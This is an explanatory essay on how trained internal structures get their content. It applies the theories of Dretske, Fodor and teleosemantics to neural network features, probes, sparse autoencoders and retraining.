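# How learned internal structures get their content from training

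## What representation, content and training mean

A theory of content is meant to explain how a physical state inside a brain or a machine can be about something outside it. Philosophers developed most current theories from the late 1970s onwards, with people and animals in mind. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face the same problem, because they find states inside trained networks that respond to recognisable things and want to know what those states stand for. According to one family of theories, what a state is about depends on how it came to exist, and above all on what happened while the brain or network was learning.

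Suppose that, before learning, nothing inside a network or a young animal singles out cows. After a few million photographs, or a few months on a farm, some number in the network goes up, or some of the animal's neurons fire, when a cow is in view and mostly not otherwise. It is natural to say that this state is about cows, but it presumably also responds to large brown animals, to certain patterns of light on the camera sensor or the eye, and occasionally to a horse at dusk. What makes "cow" the right description of it?

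Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing or a pattern of numbers in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. Similarly, in the printed word "cow", size and colour belong to the ink rather than to the meaning. Vehicles cause other vehicles and eventually behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the content is the external condition that makes sense of those causes and effects.

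*Misrepresentation* happens when a state occurs but what it represents is not the case, as when the cow state occurs in front of the horse. Many philosophers think that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. A state counts as that belief only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. A theory on which no state can be mistaken therefore leaves out part of what it was supposed to explain.

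The same entry separates two questions. The first is why a state represents anything at all. A person's heart rate rises and falls with excitement, but few people would say that it represents excitement. The second is why a state represents one thing rather than another, such as cows rather than the broader category of cows or horses. A full theory has to answer both, though the philosophical debate has mostly concentrated on the second.

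### Why causes alone leave no room for error

The obvious way to explain a state's content is by what causes it. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, so resemblance can't determine which twin it depicts. It is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent interest in causal accounts to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe that used this kind of case.

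The simplest version of the idea, which philosophers call the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. More precisely, a type of state has the content "there is an F here" exactly when every state of that type is caused by an F. Hardly anyone defends this theory, but its problems have shaped nearly all later theories.

Suppose that Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and that a small fox causes it one day. We want to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat, but the crude theory rules this out. On that theory, the content of a belief is whatever always causes beliefs of its type. Since a fox caused this one, the content must be "cat or small fox" rather than "cat", and so Joan's belief was true. The same applies to any other apparent mistake, because each new cause is added to the content.

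The *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984, is that a causal theory needs a principled reason to say that a state means "cat" and not "cat or small fox".

Replacing "always causes" with a looser statistical link doesn't help. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine that a region of the human brain that responds to faces responds in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. (Actual measurements do show differences.) If representing something only means correlating with it, the region represents faces-or-outlets, and its response to an outlet is never an error. The paper also points out that correlation gives a single response too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a bit of surface texture.

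Some signs can't be false. If smoke means fire in the way that spots mean measles, then wherever there is smoke, there was a fire. Information as Fred Dretske defines it can't be false either, because a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that thing certain. But a thought can be meaningful and still be false, and a theory that starts from causes or information has to explain how that is possible.

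One repair counts only the causes that operate under good conditions, such as decent light, a sensible distance and a clear view. This excludes foxes seen at dusk. But the image of a cat on the retina also causes the state in good light, so the repair doesn't explain why the state is about the cat and not the image. Fodor also objected that even if the state means "cat" in good light, it is not clear why it should still mean "cat" in bad light, where the mistakes happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal for separating the causes that fix content from the rest has won general agreement.

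Theories that appeal to learning base a state's content on what happened while the state was forming, rather than on what causes it in good conditions. Some use the information the state carried then, and others use the function it acquired. A fox that appears later can cause the state without changing what the state is about, so these theories at least have the right form to explain error.

### What training does to a network

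An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by one of the adjustable numbers, called a *weight*, and adds up the results. It then makes a simple change to the total, such as turning a negative total into zero, and passes the result on. The number it passes on is its *activation*. For example, when the input is a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last layer might give a score for "cow".

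A trained network's weights hold whatever it has learned and stay fixed while it runs. The network computes new activations for each input. When it misrepresents a horse as a cow, a pattern of activations occurs at the wrong moment because of the weights.

The weights start out more or less random. Engineers then show the network an example, compare its output with the desired one, and express the difference as a single number, the error $L$. For each weight $w$, a calculation gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight went up slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

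$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, and training repeats it over a very large number of examples. The procedure doesn't reserve any part of the network for cows. If a state that responds to cows forms in one of the middle layers, it does so because the adjustments that happened to build it also reduced the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, makes the general point that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

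Language models go through the same process with text. During *pre-training*, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the same weights on a smaller set of examples, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions or fits people's preferences. Engineers also save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. These are useful to anyone who thinks that history matters to content, because they let researchers examine an internal state as it was halfway through training, whereas an animal's learning leaves no such record.

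### Finding a feature and giving it a label

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. This would be simplest if each neuron had a single content, but many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe what a neuron with a single content would look like. It would be strongly active at the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation by hand would push the output towards or away from blue things.

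Researchers look at whole layers. The activations of a thousand-unit layer are a list of a thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of units, and inputs differ in how far along it they lie. An early and well-known finding about word representations was that the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen".

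A *feature* is a property that part of a network responds to, and researchers usually identify it with a direction of this kind. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a feature is a property of the input, such as "animal" or "has four legs", that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues instead define it as a geometric structure in the activations. The word is therefore used both for a content and for the vehicle that carries it. Williams and colleagues object to this double use because it conflates what a network represents with which part of it does the representing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already considered several definitions, including any function of the input and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that a satisfactory one is hard to find.

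One of the two main tools for finding features is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, they collect a layer's activations for pictures with and without cows, label them, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe then classifies new pictures accurately, the layer contains information about cows in an easily readable form.

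A probe can only find what somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network, which takes the activations $h$ of the first, turns them into a much longer list $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Its training lowers the sum

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt version. The first term punishes bad copies. The second punishes activity in the long list, so that for any one input almost every entry stays at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The hope is that each rarely active entry will then respond to one thing. These entries are the features that researchers go on to label. They depend on the tool as well as on the network, though: Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of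 their features.

There can be millions of these entries, so another language model usually writes the labels. That model receives passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The label's score rises with the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so both the label and its score are based only on correlations.

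Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labels of this sort on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. One feature from the middle of the network, labelled as mentions of coffee, matched its label well. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, so it was probably not just detecting a string of letters. A feature from a late layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.

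A label such as "cow feature" or "truth direction" is a fairly strong claim about content. It implies that it would be an error for the state to occur in response to a horse or a false sentence. A successful probe shows much less. It may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A sufficiently complex probe can even get good results from noise, so careful studies also train one on random labels and compare the two. The later layers may also make no use of the information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this is not yet enough to show that the model represents refusal there.

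Researchers have already had this argument about truth directions. Several groups trained probes that predicted from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour suited to its content. Williams and colleagues recount that later researchers built better test sets and changed the activations directly to see whether the outputs changed as they should.

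Experiments of that kind improve on correlation because they can show that the network uses a state, but they don't always show what the state is about. Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the late coffee feature while the model was completing a sentence about a funeral, and the model wrote "casket" where it would otherwise have written "coffin". This supports reading the feature as one for the letters "coff", in which case only its label is wrong. But someone could still say that the feature is about coffee, and that its activity in the funeral sentence is a mistake that affects what the model writes, much as Joan might take a saucer of milk out to a fox because she believes it is a cat. Ruling that out requires a reason why a state's content should depend on how it is used now and not on how it was learned.

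## How the information received in learning fixes content

Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* contains one of the earliest systematic theories in which learning determines content. Roughly, a structure in the brain stands for what it carried information about while it was forming. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, his summary of the book, calls information the raw material of minds. He rejected the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that a signal carries information only once somebody interprets it, because that view takes for granted the ability to interpret, which a theory of content has to explain. He wanted a definition of information under which fuel gauges and neurons carry it whether or not anyone reads them.

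### When a signal carries information

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a source produces and how much of it reaches a receiver. A throw of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes, so it generates $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. The theory averages over all the signals a channel might transmit and leaves out what any single signal is about. The amounts of information in two messages can be averaged, but Dretske remarks that there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

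What he kept was the theory's use of conditional probabilities. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ exactly when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given its reading, it is certain that there is. The second condition excludes anything that was certain without the signal. Background knowledge matters because it can make a weak message strong. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she also knows that his other pieces block every remaining square but one, the same message carries the information that the knight is on that one.

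These probabilities have to reflect a lawful connection. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in the first carries information only about the first room, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72. Its reading matches the second room's temperature only by coincidence.

Dretske required a probability of 1 because a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were .9. A signal could make it .91 probable that an animal is brown and .91 probable that it is a cow, and so carry both pieces of information. But the probability that it is a brown cow might still be lower than .9 (about .83 if the two are independent), in which case the signal would not carry the information that it is a brown cow.

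He also wanted information to survive copying. According to his *xerox principle*, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of .9 the principle fails, because two links of .91 each meet the threshold, but the probability from end to end can drop to about .83. After ten such links it could be as low as .39.

Finally, he saw no other threshold that would keep information tied to knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, it is probably red, but nobody can know it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Raising the probability from .94 to .99 would not change this.

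Critics replied that probabilities of 1 hardly ever occur in the world, since the senses are fallible and instruments break. Dretske answered that everyone who measures information holds something fixed. Engineers call a voltmeter reliable while ignoring the possibility that its spring could weaken or that a prankster could tamper with its leads. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it contains air. Dretske calls the fixed background *channel conditions* and sets the probability of its failing at zero. He admits that the choice of what belongs in it is partly pragmatic.

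He did not exclude every unlikely possibility in this way. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door lacks the information that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. The information a person receives therefore depends heavily on which alternatives are relevant, and the dispute over learning is largely about that question.

### One piece of information out of many

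A signal normally carries many pieces of information. If it carries the information that a figure is a square, it also carries the information that the figure is a rectangle and not a circle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, by the xerox principle, that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske describes the further pieces as *nested* in the first. A belief need not include the nested information, since a person can believe that the bell is ringing without having any thought about the button.

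The 1981 book therefore counts only one piece of the information a structure carries as its content. As Jonathan Cohen explains in *Information and Content*, a survey of theories of this type, this is the piece that isn't nested in any other information the structure carries. If a structure carries the information that something is a square, its content can't be "rectangle", because that information is nested in "square". A structure that also responds to oblongs doesn't carry the information that something is a square, so its content could be "rectangle".

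Forming such a structure from sensory experience involves discarding information. Dretske compares seeing to taking a photograph. When he sees a red apple in a white bowl, his experience carries information about its colour, its size and what lies beside it. His belief that it is an apple includes none of this. He calls the detailed form *analog* and the reduced form *digital*. Similarly, someone glancing around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28.

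On this view, losing information makes recognition possible. A program that recognises the letter A has to produce the same internal result for large and small, upright and tilted examples, which means discarding information about size and angle. If it passed on everything it received, it wouldn't be recognising anything. A two-year-old may see a daisy as clearly as an adult does, but she still has to learn to extract the information that it is a daisy from what she sees.

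Dretske's distinction between analog and digital form also applies to probes. When a probe detects "cow" in an early layer of a network, the information may be there only in analog form, mixed with information about the background and the light. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network has a structure for cows. On Dretske's account, such a structure would have to respond in the same way to cows of different colours, sizes and positions.

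### How learning gives a structure its role

Information can't be false, so Dretske needs a further step to explain error, which he introduces with a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and the place is dry. Blue ink as a *type* has the function of carrying information about water, because that is how people make and use maps. An individual patch, or *token*, gets its meaning from the type, and it can fail to perform that function.

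Dretske proposes that neural structures acquire their jobs through learning, rather than having them assigned by convention. To teach a child what a bird is, we show her birds and other things and tell her when she is right. If this succeeds, a structure develops in her head that responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Dretske says that how this happens is, as far as he is concerned, "a miracle". In a neural network, gradient descent is the corresponding process. Suppose the child then sees an airplane and says "bird". The airplane has triggered a token of a type that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so she has represented the airplane as a bird, and her belief is false.

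The book distinguishes learning from later use. During learning, teachers take care that the incoming signals are strong and clear enough to deliver the required information. Once the structure exists, weaker or misleading signals can trigger it. The information that arrived during learning fixes the structure's content, while the truth of a later token depends on what is there when it occurs. A token can therefore have that content and still be false, which the crude causal theory could not allow.

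One consequence is that a structure can't misrepresent anything while the learner is still acquiring it. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, lecture notes from the University of Houston, point out that this seems backwards, since learners make most of their mistakes early on. The notes also suggest that an early mistake may be a mismatch between what the learner does and what would be good for it, without any internal state being false. That reply is easier to accept for a network, because the error $L$ can be large early in training, before any structure in the middle of the network stands for anything.

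The bird example does not explain why the child's structure means "bird" and not something else that is true of every bird she saw. Dretske takes up this question for "water". By a law of nature, everything the teacher calls water contains oxygen, so each signal that carries the information "this is water" also carries the information "this contains oxygen". Dretske argues that the child still does not acquire the concept of oxygen, because if we test her on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, she will not respond.

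Behind this test is a claim about causes. Suppose your friend always knocks three times, pauses, and knocks three times more. The pattern carries the information that he has arrived, and the pattern is what makes you believe it. The noise also frightens a fly, but any knocking of the same loudness would have done that, so the information is not what frightened the fly. In the same way, the properties of the signal that make the child respond are those that carry information about water, "or some approximation thereto", as Dretske adds. (He expects further experience to refine the concept.)

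This works for oxygen because many things contain oxygen without being water. Cohen points out that the 1981 rule fails when a law of nature makes two properties always occur together. Each piece of information is then nested in the other, and since nested information can't be content, neither qualifies.

### Fodor's two complaints

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He first objected that there is no moment when practice stops and use in earnest begins. A child uses a new word correctly, then wrongly, accepts a correction, and gradually needs less help. Such a vague boundary is hard to reconcile with Dretske's theory, though not with many others, because the same response to an airplane helps to fix the content before the boundary and is false after it. Dretske also can't say that learning ends when the structure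 comes to mean "bird" because, as Cohen points out, this would define the learning period by the content that it has to explain.

Fodor added that the theory covers only learned structures, so an innate representation could never be false. This objection might be serious for animals, but it hardly affects networks whose weights start out more or less random.

He regards all this as preliminary to a second objection, about what would have happened if the training had gone differently. He states it using letters, while Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II* and the next chapter, uses mice and shrews, which look much alike.

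Suppose a child learns "mouse" in a place without shrews, and the lessons go perfectly, so that the structure responds to every mouse she sees and to nothing else. A week after the lessons end, a shrew runs past and triggers the structure. Dretske wants to count this as a mistake. But if a shrew can trigger the structure now, and the child hasn't changed since the lessons, then a shrew would have triggered it during the lessons too, if one had turned up. The lessons therefore connected the structure with mice or shrews, so its content is "mouse or shrew" and the child's response to the shrew is correct.

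Dretske's own definition makes this hard to resist. If we count only the animals that appeared in the lessons, the structure occurred only with mice. His probabilities, though, are supposed to reflect laws and not a tally of cases. Once shrews are among the possible causes,

$$P(\text{mouse} \mid r) < 1 \quad \text{while} \quad P(\text{mouse or shrew} \mid r) = 1$$

and so the structure never carried the information that something was a mouse, even in the lessons. The disjunction problem is back.

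### Replies open to Dretske

Dretske could try to treat the absence of shrews as a channel condition, like the sound spring in the voltmeter, though this doesn't fit well with the rest of his theory. The probability of a shrew would then be zero during the lessons, and the structure would have carried the information "mouse" after all. This has some appeal if there are no shrews nearby, but shrews in the next valley could still turn up, like Johnny, the twin who seldom comes home early but might. Fodor also reports that Dretske had discussed a planet with two water-like liquids, H₂O and XYZ, and a learner who only ever meets XYZ. Dretske held that this learner's concept covers both liquids. By the same reasoning, a child who learns from mice alone on a planet that also has shrews acquires the concept "mouse or shrew".

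Another option is to count only what actually happened. Artiga (2012) describes one such proposal by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who took it from Dretske's idea of a learning period. On Prinz's view, a concept can represent only what caused it to arise, its *incipient cause*. Mice caused the child's concept and shrews did not, so the concept cannot represent shrews, regardless of what shrews would have caused.

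Dretske can't simply adopt this. He argued that the child has a concept of water and not of oxygen because she wouldn't respond to rust, but rust was not in her lessons either. If responses to new samples can exclude oxygen, it is hard to see why they can't include shrews. Another problem affects both Dretske and Prinz. Every mouse in the lessons was also a small furry animal and, trivially, a mouse-or-shrew, so the learning history shows which animals caused the concept but not yet which of their properties it is about.

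Fodor suggested a reply on Dretske's behalf. If a shrew had appeared during the lessons and the child had called it a "mouse", the teacher would have corrected her, but no teacher would have corrected her for calling a mouse a "mouse". Like Fodor's objection, this reply relies on what would have happened, and it does separate mice from shrews. But Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept it, because the content would then come from what the teacher intended to reward rather than from the connection between the structure and the world. The theory was meant to explain how any state can be about anything, so it can't start from a teacher whose intentions are already about mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the story of lessons and graduation may depend on the teacher's intentions from the start.

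Manfredi and Summerfield (1998) give a more limited defence of Dretske. They separate the minor problem of "looseness of fit" from the major problem of how a state can point to something that is not there. If the child's structure meant "mouse or shrew" and nothing broader, its content would be looser than we expected, but she could still be wrong about a toy mouse. Fodor's argument goes further, because it can be extended to include the toy, and then any other cause, until no mistake is possible. Manfredi and Summerfield develop a response that Dretske could give to the major problem. They don't think it succeeds, but they argue that it is as good as Fodor's own response to a similar challenge.

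Fodor's rival theory does not rely on a learning period. He argues that shrews trigger the structure only because mice do, whereas mice would still trigger it if shrews did not, and that this one-way dependence makes "mouse" the content. Cummins doubts that the dependence runs only one way. If both animals trigger the structure through the same mouselike appearance, then removing the effect of that appearance would stop both from triggering it. If Fodor's theory has the same trouble with shrews as Dretske's, the problem is no special reason to give up on learning, though it remains unsolved.

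Manfredi and Summerfield also argued in *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992) that "the disjunction problem" covers several related problems, which may not have a single solution. An account of learning might then explain how error is possible and leave it to another part of the theory to settle exactly how broad a content is. Dretske's account would still have to explain error, and the shrew case counts against its explanation.

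Cummins separately objects that people and animals learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. A child who has finished learning "mouse" may still mistake a dark leaf for one, and she may have done so during the lessons. If she did, the probability that a mouse was present when her structure was active never reached 1. Dretske could count only perfect learning as learning, but Cummins sees no reason to think that any learning is perfect. He concludes that the learning period is a disguised idealisation. Other philosophers base content on the information a structure would carry under ideal conditions, and Dretske, less plausibly, supposes that those conditions actually hold during learning.

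Channel conditions don't answer this. They may excuse Dretske from considering pranksters and hallucinations, but leaves and poor light are part of the ordinary world in which the child learns. If he lowered the threshold instead, he would lose the xerox principle, and he would make the disjunction problem worse in one respect. For any signal,

$$P(\text{mouse or shrew} \mid r) \geq P(\text{mouse} \mid r)$$

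so a rule that gives a structure the content it correlates with best can never prefer "mouse" to the disjunction. The seminar notes consider saying that the structure means "mouse" because mice are its usual cause. In that case the content would depend on how many shrews happened to be about, and a good year for shrews could change what the child thinks.

### A network with frozen weights

Both of Fodor's complaints can be stated precisely using a trained network, although none of these philosophers was writing about one. Suppose engineers train a network to sort photographs of animals, one of its units becomes active for mice, and the training set contains no shrews. After a final adjustment, they stop training and the weights stay fixed. The network later receives a photograph of a shrew, and the mouse unit becomes active.

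Fodor's complaint that learning has no definite end is much weaker here. Training ended with a particular update, and the engineers logged which one. The training period is the time during which the program was changing the weights, so anyone can identify it without knowing what any unit represents. That meets Cohen's demand for a definition that doesn't presuppose content. Some vagueness remains because the end date applies to the network as a whole. The mouse unit's responses may have stopped changing halfway through, and it is not obvious whether its own learning period ended then or at the final update. Checkpoints would at least show when the responses stopped changing.

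The shrew complaint is as strong as before. Fodor had to stipulate that the child hadn't changed between the lessons and the shrew, but frozen weights make this stipulation unnecessary. Let $a(x, \theta)$ be the activation of the mouse unit for a photograph $x$ when the weights are $\theta$, and let $\theta_N$ be the weights after the last of $N$ updates. We know that $a(\text{shrew}, \theta_N)$ is high. The weights just before that update, $\theta_{N-1}$, differ from $\theta_N$ by one small step, so $a(\text{shrew}, \theta_{N-1})$ was almost certainly high too. If the engineers saved a checkpoint, they can load it and measure how the unit would have responded to the shrew during training.

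The reply about the teacher also looks different. The program adjusts the weights only after it has computed an output, so a shrew in the training set would have activated the mouse unit before any correction, as Fodor's argument requires. The adjustments would then have depended on the label. If the label was "shrew", they would have worked against the answer "mouse" and might have made the unit less responsive to shrews. If the people who prepared the data had no category for shrews and labelled them "mouse", the adjustments would have strengthened the unit's response to shrews.

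During training a label is a number in a file, so nobody has to intend anything for the correction to happen. But people chose the labels, and their concepts determined which way the correction would go. A network might then get its content from people, as a map does. That could be enough for a researcher who wants to know what to call a feature, but not for Dretske, who wanted to explain how something can have content without getting it from people. The reply also changes his theory, because it makes content depend on which responses training would have kept as well as on the information received. Dretske later moved partly in this direction, arguing that learning *recruits* a structure to control behaviour because of what the structure indicates.

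His demand for a probability of 1 is no easier to meet in a network. A classifier that labels 98 of every 100 new photographs correctly falls short. Even one that labels every training photograph correctly may not meet the demand, because a large network can memorise its examples, and a perfect record on a fixed set is still only an observed frequency, not the lawful connection he requires.

Cohen reports an example from the philosopher Barry Loewer, in which a child could learn from pictures alone that "aardvark" refers to aardvarks. If the information received in learning fixed the content, the word should perhaps refer to pictures of aardvarks. The animal network has likewise received only photographs, so when its mouse unit responds to a photograph of a mouse, we can ask whether it correctly represents a mouse or a picture of one. Dretske's 1986 proposal, on which a state can represent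 a distant object that affects it by several different routes, was partly meant to answer questions like this.

### When training starts again

A sharp end to training helps Dretske only if no more training follows, and engineers often train a finished network further. Suppose engineers put the animal network into use in March, it responds to a shrew in April, and they fine-tune it in June on data that gives shrews their own label. The question is then whether the April response was a mistake.

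If the learning period ended in March, Dretske can say that the unit was mistaken in April (leaving the shrew complaint aside). If the March and June training belong to one long learning period, the unit had no settled content in April and so couldn't have been mistaken. The network and the photograph are the same in both cases. The difference comes from what the engineers did two months later, and it would be strange if they could remove an April error by resuming training in June.

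It is more natural to treat each stretch of training as a separate learning period. A unit then has the content that the most recent completed stretch gave it, and the April response remains a mistake whatever happens in June. Dretske would have to accept that a structure can go through several learning periods, and he would need to say how much retraining it takes to replace a content. A fine-tuning run that changes every weight slightly but leaves the mouse unit's responses unchanged presumably shouldn't count as teaching it "mouse" again.

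Even this depends on gaps in the training. If a network adjusts its weights after every input it receives in use, the engineers' log shows no last update. Each response is then part of the training for the next one, and Fodor's complaint applies to the network just as it did to the child.

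## How use during learning gives a structure a function

In his 1981 theory, Dretske based a structure's content on the information it received while it was forming, regardless of how the animal then used the structure. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he gave behaviour a much larger role. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes the new theory and compares it with what neuroscientists then knew about conditioning.

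Dretske's theory starts from *indication*, which Lockery and Stich describe as a strong and lawful correlation. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. In a dry region, it may also indicate that the year was wet. A state can indicate many things without representing any of them. Dretske argues that a state comes to represent one of the things it indicates when learning gives the state control of a movement because it indicates that thing. He calls this *recruitment*.

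### What triggers a movement and what shaped it

Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of a state can affect what an animal does. A man goes to the kitchen because he thinks there is beer in the fridge, but a biologist could in principle trace every muscle contraction to nerve impulses without mentioning beer. Dretske argued that the biologist's explanation would still leave something out.

Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and the current started a motor. These events are the *triggering* cause of the movement. They don't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend connected the thermostat to the door to cool the house, or to let the dog out in hot weather. Whatever led to this arrangement is the *structuring* cause.

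The friend had a purpose in mind, so the garage example can't explain how meaning first arises. Dretske's main example has no such designer. A rat lives in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that can deliver food. The lever works only while a light is on. From the start, some state C in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on (several states probably do), but C doesn't yet make the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on, and food arrives. As this repeats, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M.

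After training, the light triggers C and C triggers M. C didn't trigger M before, and it does now partly because C indicated the light and the food depended on the light. A state that indicated the temperature of the cage would not have gained control of M in this way. According to Dretske, C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, and this is what it represents (Lockery and Stich doubt that functions can pick out one description so precisely). If a reflection later triggers C while the light is off, C fails to perform its function and the rat misrepresents its surroundings.

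On this theory, the rat's other light-indicating states represent nothing if they never gained control of any behaviour. Likewise, a network's activations would not represent a property that a probe can read from them but that the network does not use. The theory also seems to tolerate imperfect learning, which was a serious problem in 1981. If indication requires only a strong correlation, C could have occurred once or twice in the dark during training and still represent the light.

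Lockery and Stich checked this against experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon and connect directly to motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron afterwards produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The shock came regardless of what the slug did, so this was classical conditioning, not learning from the results of an action. But we can still ask the same question about structure, which is why this neuron gained more control of the gill than its neighbour, and the answer again refers to what the neuron indicated.

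Learning in the slug also strengthened an existing connection rather than growing a new one. Lockery and Stich don't think this is a problem for Dretske, because his account only requires that what a neuron indicates explains why its connection got stronger. The same point applies to artificial networks, whose connections are also in place before training.

### Selected effects

Philosophers of biology have a theory of functions that might explain why recruitment would give a state a *function*, in the sense of something it is supposed to do. Biologists mention that stings protect the colony when they explain why honeybees have them, although it seems odd for an effect to explain its own cause. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with a concise solution in 1970, which is that natural selection preserved stings because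 they had protected colonies in the past.

According to the *selected-effects theory*, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The theory therefore allows for malfunction. A badly deformed heart may be unable to pump blood, but that is still its function, because past hearts were selected for pumping it.

The definition requires selection in order to rule out effects that merely explain why a thing persists. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The leak persists because it knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it, but surely this isn't its function. The selected-effects theory agrees, since nothing selected the leak over some alternative.

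Teleosemantics derives the content of a state from functions of this kind. If only evolution can supply these functions, the theory has trouble explaining how a state can represent something new. Owls may have evolved states that represent voles, but traffic lights are too recent for humans to have evolved a state that represents them. Garson and Papineau respond in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that learning is also a selection process, so it can also give states functions.

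In one thought experiment, a rat is in an unfamiliar place that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons tends to fire at red things and another at blue things. Both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat, the "red" neuron through synapse S1 and the "blue" neuron through synapse S2. When the rat approaches a red thing, S1 is active and the rat eats. When it approaches a blue thing, S2 is active and the rat tries to eat but gets no food. As a result, S1 survives and S2 disappears. S1 outlasted S2 because it caused feeding, so causing feeding is now its function.

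Garson and Papineau derive a content from this function by asking what must be true when S1 is active for the feeding to succeed. Something edible must be present, so S1's activity represents something edible, although on Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics it represents something red. The vehicle is the synapse's activity. Garson and Papineau expect the same reasoning to apply to a long pathway, or to a group of synapses that learning strengthens over another group, so the theory doesn't depend on a single synapse having its own content.

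Garson and Papineau cite research on dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release when an animal receives an unexpected reward. A plausible hypothesis is that dopamine selectively strengthens the synapses that just helped produce the rewarded behaviour. They admit that the link between dopamine and strengthening is less well understood than the response to unexpected reward. This evidence makes their story about the rat biologically plausible, but the two-synapse case is still a thought experiment.

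### Does selection need reproduction?

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that some kinds of learning are selection but many are not. Her definition of selection, adapted from Hull, Langman and Glenn, requires repeated cycles in which varied items interact with their environment and, as a result, some leave more copies than others. A process without copying is only sorting. For example, harder rocks on a beach outlast softer ones, but their hardness has no function because rocks don't leave copies of themselves.

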